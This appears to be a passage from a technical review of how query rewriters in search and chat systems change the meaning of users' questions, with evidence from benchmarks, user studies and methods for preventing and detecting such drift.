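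Scoring rewriters against a single reference answer gives some too much credit and others too little. BIRD's reference answer to "Who is the tallest superhero?" is one hero, although two are tied. A rewriter that changed the question to "Name one of the tallest superheroes" would have decided for the user how to handle the tie and still scored full marks. One that asked for all the tallest superheroes would be closer to what many users want, but BIRD would mark the answer wrong.

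The same rewrite could pass on one benchmark and fail on another, because benchmark writers handle ties differently. When a question asks for an extreme value without mentioning ties, BIRD's reference queries return one row in over 90% of cases. In two older sets of questions, on geography and restaurants, the reference queries return one row in only 21 of 247 cases.

Studies of rewriting often score only the final answer because their datasets lack the data needed to score anything else. *Read the Docs Before Rewriting* (2025), for example, tested a rewriter on datasets that had neither reference rewrites nor labels for the relevant documents. *AdaRewriter* (2025) describes two main ways to evaluate rewrites, which are to measure their word overlap with a reference rewrite and to measure how well the search performs. Neither directly checks whether the rewrite keeps the meaning of the user's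 question.

When researchers do check the rewrite, they often use embeddings to measure its similarity to the original question. *CQC-RAG* (2026) reports an average similarity above 0.93 between original queries and their rewrites, and concludes that its method prevents semantic drift. *Can Synthetic Query Rewrites Capture User Intent Better than Humans* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from averages of about 0.97, although the rewrites were about 25% longer than the original questions. As the vaccine example showed, scores this high don't rule out that a rewrite dropped a "not".

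Asking a model to judge the answers doesn't necessarily reveal that the question changed, because the judge may prefer an answer that is good but addresses the changed question, as in the experiment with WildChat conversations.

*WeFair* avoids the problem by scoring the rewrite itself. Its semantic evaluation can also accept a faithful rewrite that an exact comparison would reject for being worded differently from the reference. Scoring rewrites takes more work than scoring answers, because someone has to decide for each query what the user's history supports.

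### When a small rewording changes a great deal

The second premise is weakest for systems that search. The search found the right passage for only 21% of the incomplete questions, and even changes that kept the meaning had large effects. In a question about the Hamilton Electors, a group in US politics, one person replaced "they" with the group's name, and only a third of the first 1,000 passages stayed the same. In other cases, a missing apostrophe, as in "Netflixs", was enough to produce a wrong answer.

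Adaptive retrieval, in which the model decides whether and what to search, can be just as unstable. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* compared whether a model chose to search when given an original question and when given each of two human rewrites. On the worst dataset, at least one rewrite reversed the decision in 55% of cases. On questions that need several facts, spelling errors also lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy from 63.4% to 50.6%. In a test with embedding-based search, human rewrites lowered it from 59.2% to 43.4%.

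So rewording can have visible consequences, and the second premise can't be a general rule. But these rewrites were meant to keep the meaning. If results change this often even when the meaning stays the same, a changed result is weak evidence that the question changed.

The effect also seems to weaken before it reaches the answer, which is the only stage the user sees. In one of the systems tested, the similarity of the search queries correlated strongly with whether the system retrieved different documents (−0.75) and less strongly with whether it missed the documents it needed (−0.35). Missing those documents was only weakly correlated with the loss of accuracy (−0.20). The measures differ, so the comparison isn't exact.

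One question asks which film's director was born earlier, *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert* or *Harvest: 3,000 Years*. Working from a person's rewrite, the system ended up searching for a Korean film, although *Harvest* is Ethiopian. But the answer must be one of the two films, so a system that found nothing useful would still be right about half the time.

### Users who object

Users sometimes catch a misunderstanding. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) has a separate category for messages that correct a misread prompt, such as "no i mean without using boolean" and "i meant Hammett: 'Crooked Souls'". *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) distinguishes corrections like these from two less direct signs of trouble, where users rephrase the question or start a new conversation.

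*Who's That Player?* (2026), an experiment on spoken questions about sports, shows that people react to misreadings. The researchers deliberately made the system misinterpret some of the questions. Participants asked an average of 33.75 follow-up questions in those trials and 27.62 in the others. They corrected the system more explicitly when it displayed how it had interpreted their questions. Misreadings may be easier to notice in sports, since people can often see which player they meant.

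In everyday use, open objections seem to be less common. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 students, collected over a year. The word "wrong" appeared as a sign of disagreement in 80 of them, "doesn't work" in 34 and "try again" in 6. These counts miss corrections that were worded differently, including most of the "no, I meant" kind, so they don't give a complaint rate. ChatGPT apologized 415 times, which suggests students objected more often than the word counts imply.

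Other students left. One was looking for recent novels, and ChatGPT gave an invented title with a detailed plot summary. When the student asked where to find the book, ChatGPT could suggest only bookshops and libraries. The student then asked one unrelated question and ended the session. Nothing in such a record marks the session as a failure. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) notes that a person may end a conversation because the response was good or because they gave up, and that a transcript often can't show which.

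Even a user who objects to an answer may not get a correction. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) tested how models respond when a user challenges an answer. On answerable questions, the GPT model kept its incorrect response in about 72% of cases and the Phi model in 75% to 82%. A user who gets the same answer again may conclude that it was right.

### Why a visible failure may not expose the rewrite

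Suppose the traveller who asked for hotels that don't charge for breakfast gets the Dogwood, goes there and has to pay. The failure is now obvious, but several different errors could have caused it:

- The rewriter dropped the condition about breakfast.
- The rewriter kept the condition, but the search found an outdated page.
- The search found the right page, and the answering model misread it.
- The hotel's own page was wrong.

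These four cases look identical to the traveller, who would naturally reply "No, I meant hotels with free breakfast" to any of them. Most users also don't know that a rewriter exists. The students in the ChatGPT study often explained a lapse by saying the model "forgot" something, and Ammari and colleagues found no messages in which a student asked what the system was or whether it could search the web.

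A successful correction can permanently hide the cause of the error. The system may rewrite the traveller's second message too, but the rewriter is likely to keep the condition this time because the message is all about it. The traveller gets a correct list and has no reason to investigate, while the rewriter goes on dropping the same condition from other people's questions.

To identify the cause, someone would need to see the rewrite and run a correct version of the question through the same system. Vakulenko and colleagues could do both because annotators had already rewritten every question by hand. A live service has the rewrite if it keeps its logs, but nobody writes a correct version of a question that a user has just typed.

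## Ways to prevent and detect changes of meaning

The simplest way to prevent semantic drift is to leave good questions unchanged, but it is hard to recognize them before the model rewrites them.

### Leaving good questions alone

*Not All Queries Need Rewriting* compared the nDCG@10 scores of several policies on its three collections, using the released MPNet search model. Under selective rewriting, the system searched with the original question whenever a small program predicted that a rewrite would make the results worse. The last row shows what a perfect predictor would have achieved.

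| Policy | Average | FiQA | TREC-COVID | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never rewrite | 0.556 | 0.500 | 0.513 | 0.656 |
| Always rewrite | 0.554 | 0.448 | 0.559 | 0.655 |
| Rewrite selectively | 0.563 | 0.499 | 0.537 | 0.653 |
| Rewrite only on TREC-COVID | 0.572 | 0.500 | 0.559 | 0.656 |
| Perfect choice for each question | 0.604 | 0.530 | 0.594 | 0.689 |

Selective rewriting beat constant rewriting on the financial questions in FiQA, but it didn't significantly beat never rewriting on any collection (p > 0.12).

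One reason is that the program could barely tell harmful rewrites from harmless ones. It used how many words were new, how much the length had changed, and whether the rewrite shared fewer words with the relevant documents. On FiQA it flagged 86.5% of the harmful rewrites, but only 38.9% of the rewrites it flagged were harmful. Since 35.3% of all the rewrites were harmful, flagging at random would have been almost as accurate. These figures imply that the program flagged the rewrites of about 509 of the 648 questions. Selective rewriting therefore left most FiQA questions unchanged, which explains why its score is nearly identical to the score for never rewriting.

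A live system would probably do worse because it can't measure the third feature, which requires knowing in advance which documents are relevant. Even a perfect predictor would have raised the FiQA score only from 0.500 to 0.530.

Choosing whether to rewrite worked better when the choice was made for a whole collection than for each question. However, the rule "rewrite only on TREC-COVID" was chosen after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new collections. Kotte recommends leaving questions unchanged by default in fields with stable terminology, and rewriting mainly where documents and users have several names for the same thing. Where training data exists, he prefers to train the search model. Extra training on financial questions raised MPNet's FiQA score by 1.4% and BGE's by 4.3%, with no risk of semantic drift because the question stays the same.

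A system that never rewrites questions avoids drift, but it fails on follow-ups such as "When?" Cloudflare's newer design rewrites only follow-up questions, which is a reasonable compromise, though their meaning can still drift.

### Restricting what the rewriter may change

If a system has to rewrite questions, a developer can tell the rewriter what not to change. Kotte tested three prompts on the 648 financial questions. The last column shows how the rewrites changed the share of a question's words that also occur in its relevant documents.

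| Prompt | Main instruction | Questions with worse results | Change in shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | keep technical terms, names, numbers and acronyms exactly; add no constraints; keep the length similar | 23.6% | −2.5 points |
| Standard | preserve the intent, improve clarity and add relevant context | 35.3% | −1.4 points |
| Expansive | write a detailed, explicit version, with added context if helpful | 42.4% | −21.0 points |

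The minimal prompt made the results worse for about 153 questions, compared with 229 for the standard prompt and 275 for the expansive one. This is the most direct evidence that tighter instructions reduce harm. The loss of shared words can't fully explain the harm, because the minimal prompt lost slightly more of them than the standard prompt but made results worse for fewer questions.

The test results don't include how many questions each prompt improved, which matters because a cautious rewriter has fewer chances both to help and to harm. The test also measures search results rather than changes of meaning, so the 23.6% includes rewrites that kept the meaning.

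The minimal prompt covers swapped terms, lost numbers and invented conditions, but not negations, exclusions or who does what to whom. A developer who copied it would have to add those, and the model might still not follow the instructions.

A stricter method is to let the rewriter choose only from a fixed list of edits. *Rewrite What Matters* describes mRewriter-R1, a model that rewrites questions in many languages before another model answers them. It picks an edit from the list and applies it at each of three steps. The first step handles language, for example by translating the whole question or only its key terms. The second handles structure, for example by grouping the facts about each person. The third handles meaning, for example by replacing a pronoun with a name.

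The answering model solved 73.9% of school mathematics problems in 11 languages when the questions were rewritten using the menu, compared with 65.2% for the original questions. When the researchers removed the menu and allowed any rewrite, training collapsed and accuracy fell to 64.9%.

A rewriter limited to a menu of edits can still make mistakes in those edits. One of the Chinese problems is about a woman named Emily and her four children, including a daughter named Amy. In the translation step, the rewriter called both of them Emily. The third step happened to repair the error, but a rewriter with only the first step would have passed it on.

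### Keeping the original question

A later step can recover what a rewrite loses only if the original question is still available. For database questions, the experiments by Xu and colleagues support adding the user's clarification to the original request instead of merging the two. In document search, the system can search with both versions and give the original question to the model that writes the answer, so that the answer can take account of a condition such as "no dogs" even if the search missed it.

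This safeguard doesn't stop a bad rewrite from filling the results with irrelevant pages. V and colleagues developed a method for this problem, ReformIR, which judges every page by the original question:

1. A language model writes several reformulations, five in the main experiments.
2. BM25 searches with each reformulation and with the original, and the system pools the results.
3. A simple formula estimates how useful each document is. It adds up the document's BM25 scores for the different queries and for an RM3 expansion of the original, and each score has its own weight.
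4. A slower, more accurate model, MonoT5, scores a small batch of the most promising documents against the original question.
5. The system adjusts the weights to fit MonoT5's scores, then picks the next batch. It stops after 50 or 100 documents.

If MonoT5 keeps giving low scores to the documents a reformulation retrieves, the reformulation's weight falls and the system stops favouring its results. In one example, the user wanted to know the ingredients of Supartz injections. A reformulation about the purpose of the ingredients received a low weight. For this question, the share of relevant documents among the first 50 rose from 0.26 to 0.36.

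The largest reported gain over GenQR in the main experiments was on the 2021 edition of a standard set of web-search questions:

| Method | Relevant documents found in the first 50 |
|---|---|
| Original question only | 24.2% |
| GenQR | 22.4% |
| GenQR with ReformIR | 29.9% |

GenQR alone did worse than no rewriting, while ReformIR found a third more relevant documents than GenQR. With 50 reformulations, GenQR also did worse than the original question on the 2019 edition, but ReformIR's performance stayed stable. The added delay was small.

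Ranker feedback is well suited to catching reformulations that go off topic. It is less likely to catch a lost "not", because many ranking models handle negation badly, as the NevIR results showed. MonoT5 also compares documents with a single query, so a question from a conversation would first have to be rewritten to stand alone, and the method cannot detect drift in that rewrite.

*WeFair* also uses the original query as an anchor. When its rewriter produces a new query for a video search, the system ranks each video by a weighted mix of its relevance to the original and to the rewrite. It does this only if the rewriter gave a probability of 6% or less to leaving the query unchanged. Otherwise, the ranking uses only the original.

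Keeping the original query didn't help the user who searched for "education account" and wanted a particular city's education bureau. The city appeared only in earlier searches, so neither the original query nor the rewrite contained it. The original query can restore a lost condition only if it contained that condition, so the system should also keep the relevant part of the conversation.

### Checking the rewrite condition by condition

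The safeguards so far reduce the risk of drift but don't test whether a particular rewrite has drifted. A direct test compares the conditions in the two questions. Suppose a user asks:

"Which campsites near Bergen are open on 14 May, have at least 20 pitches and do not allow dogs?"

The rewriter produces:

"Which quiet campsites near Bergen open in May have more than 20 pitches and allow dogs?"

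The first step is to list the conditions in the original question, along with any from earlier messages that the user hasn't withdrawn. A model should make this list before it receives the rewrite, because the rewrite might otherwise influence which conditions it includes. Here the conditions are "near Bergen", "open on 14 May", "at least 20 pitches" and "no dogs", and the answer should be a list of campsites.

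**Step 2: Match each condition to the rewrite.**

| Original | Rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| near Bergen | near Bergen | same |
| open on 14 May | open in May | looser: includes a site that opens on 20 May |
| at least 20 pitches | more than 20 pitches | stricter: excludes a site with exactly 20 |
| dogs not allowed | dogs allowed | reversed |

**Step 3: Flag additions.** Nothing in the original matches "quiet". The word might have some support if the user had complained earlier about a noisy campsite, but without such a message it is an invented detail.

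**Step 4: Test entailment in both directions.** This is easier with statements, so the checker turns each question into a description of one campsite:

- A: "This campsite near Bergen is open on 14 May, has at least 20 pitches and does not allow dogs."
- B: "This quiet campsite near Bergen is open in May, has more than 20 pitches and allows dogs."

Neither statement follows from the other, and they contradict each other about dogs. The rewrite fails.

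When a rewrite has only one fault, the direction in which implication fails shows whether the rewrite narrowed or broadened the question. If the rewrite had only added "quiet", B would imply A but A wouldn't imply B, so the question would have been narrowed. If it had only changed "14 May" to "May", A would imply B but B wouldn't imply A, so the question would have been broadened. A rewrite such as "campsites near Bergen open 14 May, at least 20 pitches, no dogs" would pass all four steps despite its different grammar.

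Step 2 mainly checks for omissions, changes of scope and replaced wording. Step 3 checks for invented details and for choices that the user left open but the rewriter settled. Step 4 checks again for errors that the lists obscure, such as a tenant and a landlord being swapped. One serious failure should be enough to reject a rewrite, whereas in the Constraint Score, preserved conditions can offset a lost one.

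Researchers have used parts of this procedure separately, but the whole procedure is untested. Its biggest weakness is that any item missing from the first list will also be missing from every later one. The checker may also make the same mistake as the rewriter. If both treat "prepone" as "postpone", the incorrect rewrite will pass every step, so the checker should be a different model from the rewriter.

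*WeFair* used a related check to select training examples. Three models judged whether a second search kept the subject, task, type of answer and essential constraints of the first, and at least two had to accept it. This was practical because nobody was waiting for the result, but a live service has less time. In the same study, the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8 took an average of 61 seconds to rewrite a query when it reasoned first and 1.1 seconds when it didn't. A check with a reasoning model could be similarly slow, so a company might run it only on a sample of its logs and use faster rules for everything else.

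### The rule that all numbers must match

One fast check, which needs no language model, requires every number in the original to appear in the rewrite and every number in the rewrite to come from the original or the conversation. In the campsite example, the original contains 14 and 20 but the rewrite contains only 20, so the check rejects the rewrite.

In the same example, the rule catches the lost date, but it would accept "more than 20" for "at least 20", the reversed rule about dogs and the invented "quiet". It can also reject good rewrites, for instance if "a dozen" becomes "12" or "next Friday" becomes a date. A program should therefore convert numbers and dates to one format before comparing them.

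*Rewrite What Matters* measured how often mRewriter-R1 kept numbers when rewriting mathematics problems. The rewrites kept 93.28% of the key numbers, 97.42% of currency markers and 99.71% of percentage markers. Although the researchers had instructed the rewriter to preserve all facts, numbers and constraints, only 89.07% of the problems kept every key number.

The study's similarity scores were a poor guide to lost numbers. Fewer than 5% of the 2,750 rewrites scored below 0.9, but 10.93% lost a number, so at least 5.9% of the rewrites, or about 160, lost a number and still scored 0.9 or higher. Some of these losses may be harmless, such as a change from "2" to "both", but a developer who relied on the similarity score would not have known to check them.

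In mathematics, changing a number usually changes the answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* to test whether models had memorized school mathematics problems. They changed one number in each problem, intending to change the answer, and a later check found that the answer stayed the same in only about 10% of cases.

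Their results also show why comparing answers is a poor substitute for comparing numbers. They used problems that a model could already solve without writing out its reasoning, and gave it ten attempts at each edited version. On the English problems, the largest model gave the old answer at least once for 32% of the edited versions without written reasoning, and for 20% with it. Even after allowing for the 10% where the old answer was still right, the model sometimes gave the same answer despite changed numbers, all of which the number rule would have caught.

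### Training a rewriter to preserve meaning

Developers can also train a rewriter to drift less. The result depends on what the training rewards.

mRewriter-R1 received a reward only when the answering model got the right answer. By this measure it did well. It corrected 402 answers that had been wrong with the original question and spoiled 110 that had been right. (The net gain of 292 is somewhat larger than the average accuracies imply, perhaps because those come from three runs.) But this reward can't detect drift that leaves the answer unchanged. If a rewrite loses an irrelevant number, or the answering model recognizes the problem and solves it anyway, the rewriter earns the full reward.

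*WeFair* rewards the rewrite itself. Its makers argue that feedback about what people watch is a poor guide to what they meant, because an engaging video can attract a click even if it isn't what the user was looking for. They therefore use less reliable evidence early in training and the most reliable evidence last:

1. **Examples.** The model learns from about 1.5 million records to predict a user's search from what the user did before. It then studies a smaller set of examples in which people reworded their own searches, along with examples of queries that it should leave alone.
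2. **Preferences.** The model writes 64 candidates for each query. It learns to prefer the user's own rewording, or a candidate that finds a video the user later watched, over candidates that find none of those videos.
3. **Exact matching.** The model writes 32 responses for each query. A response earns 2 points if it exactly matches the user's own rewording and 0.5 if it correctly leaves the query alone. Anything else earns nothing.

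The researchers trained versions of a model with 2 billion parameters on the same total amount of data. Overall accuracy is the share of queries that the model either rewrote acceptably or correctly left alone:

| Training | Correctly left alone | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 25% | 55% |
| Examples and preferences | 23% | 57% |
| Examples and exact matching | 55% | 70% |
| All three | 53% | 73% |

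Exact matching accounted for most of the improvement, largely because it taught the model when not to rewrite. Of the queries that needed rewriting, the finished model added unsupported details to 2.4% and changed another 5.4% in unwanted ways that had some support in the history. The combined rate, about 8%, is a third of the rate for WeWrite-2B, a model of the same size, but still higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

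When the researchers also gave partial credit to rewrites that shared characters with the user's own rewording, overall accuracy fell from 70% to 47%, and the share of queries the model correctly left alone fell from 55% to 14%. This makes sense, because a rewrite can share most of its characters with the right one and still change the meaning, for example by leaving out a city's name. Rewards from a judge model and from viewing behaviour lowered accuracy about as much.

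The judge considered more than a quarter of the discouraged responses acceptable, so training with exact matching penalized many good rewrites for their wording. Exact matching also relies on the user's next search expressing the same need as the first, which the panels of models had to verify.

WeChat now uses the system, which rewrites 42% of queries. In a 10-day test against WeWrite, it raised the click rate by 3.0% and the rate of views longer than ten seconds by 2.6%, and users reworded their searches 2.4% less often. The last figure is the most relevant, since people reword a search when it goes wrong. But they may also stop because they gave up or found something else to watch, so it is weak evidence that the rewrites preserved the meaning of the queries.

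### Showing the rewrite to the user

The user knows better than any checker what the question meant, so a system can give the user a chance to object to a change of meaning. It can show the rewrite or state its assumption in the answer, as in "I took 'near the station' to mean within ten minutes on foot."

Showing users the rewritten question should work best for catching additions. A user who sees "Excel 2016" will know at once whether it is right. An omission is harder to spot because the user has to remember a condition that isn't on the screen. In the campsite example, a display that read "Not included in the search: no dogs" would be more useful than the rewrite alone, but the system would have to run something like the condition check first to produce it.

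A limited search found no study of how often people notice a wrong restatement of a typed question. The closest evidence is mixed.

*Who's That Player?*, the experiment on spoken sports questions, found that people made more explicit corrections when they could see the system's interpretation, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.039). But it measured these corrections by counting queries that contained any of 13 patterns of corrective wording, so it shows that a visible interpretation changes how people object, but not whether they end up with the right answer.

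*PleaSQLarify* (2026) tested a system that groups the possible interpretations of a database question and lets the user choose among them. The 12 participants completed 84.4% of the tasks and found the system fairly easy to use, but 7 had trouble finding their own interpretation in at least one task. They also found it especially hard to explain the difference between groups when the only difference was a subtle filter, which is the kind of detail a rewriter is likely to lose.

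Asking the user a question before answering may even make people less watchful. In *Is That Clear?*, the chatbot asked clarifying questions before half of the responses that broke a requirement:

| | No clarifying questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty responses | 180 | 180 |
| Participant later said they had noticed the fault | 50% | 40% |
| Participant named the fault in a follow-up request | 38% | 30% |

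This may be because people who have just answered a chatbot's questions assume that it understood them. The faults were in the chatbot's responses, so the figures don't apply directly to restated questions. Still, if people miss half the errors in an answer they care about, they will probably miss many in a restated question above it. Even when participants noticed a fault, they named it in only 72% of cases.

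Disclosure also takes time and attention. Three of the 12 participants in *PleaSQLarify* stopped after the fourth task for lack of time. A short restatement takes much less time, but users have to read it for every question, including the ones with no problem. Suppose it takes four seconds to read, 2 questions in 100 have drifted, and users notice half of the errors. They would spend 400 seconds reading to catch one mistake. If a check selected only 10 of the 100 questions, including both that had drifted, users would catch one mistake in 40 seconds of reading. They might also read a rare message more carefully than one that appears every time.

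Given these numbers, it is better to make spelling corrections and supported additions without telling the user, add a short note for a plausible assumption, and ask a question when a wrong guess would have serious consequences. An optional button, like the one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, adds almost no burden, but it mainly helps people who already suspect a problem.

### When the original question needs repair

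The main objection to these safeguards is that a system that protects every word of a question also preserves its faults, such as typing mistakes, missing details and words that no document contains.

In *WeFair*'s test set, 12,528 of the 19,696 queries needed a rewrite. A system that left every query alone would never introduce an error, but its overall accuracy would be only 36%. Part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's low error rate comes from caution, since it rewrote only 76.5% of the queries that needed it, compared with 94.5% for the 2-billion-parameter model. Kotte took his test questions from curated collections, but he expects rewriting to help most with the messier questions of real users, which he didn't test.

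Search terms can include synonyms, guesses and even invented passages, as long as the system uses the original question to decide which results are relevant and what the answer has to cover. But the question that the answering model receives should strictly preserve the user's meaning.

Vagueness is harder to handle because the system may have to choose one reading to give a clear answer. When the readings lead to similar answers, the system can keep the vague word and cover both readings in its answer. For example, if a user asks for hotels "near" the station, it can list the walking time to each one. When the readings lead to very different answers, the system has to ask which one the user means or state which one it chose. Either option takes the user some effort, but a silent guess would hide the vagueness from them.

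A rewrite needs to correct an error in the question only if the context shows what the user meant. The traveller who typed "do now charge" had just complained about paying for breakfast, so the first step of the condition check should list "do not charge". A rewrite with the corrected word then passes, whereas a checker that compared only the typed words would reject it.

Without the complaint, the system could ask, "Do you mean hotels that charge for breakfast or hotels that don't?" The traveller can answer in a few words, while a wrong guess would make the whole list of hotels useless.
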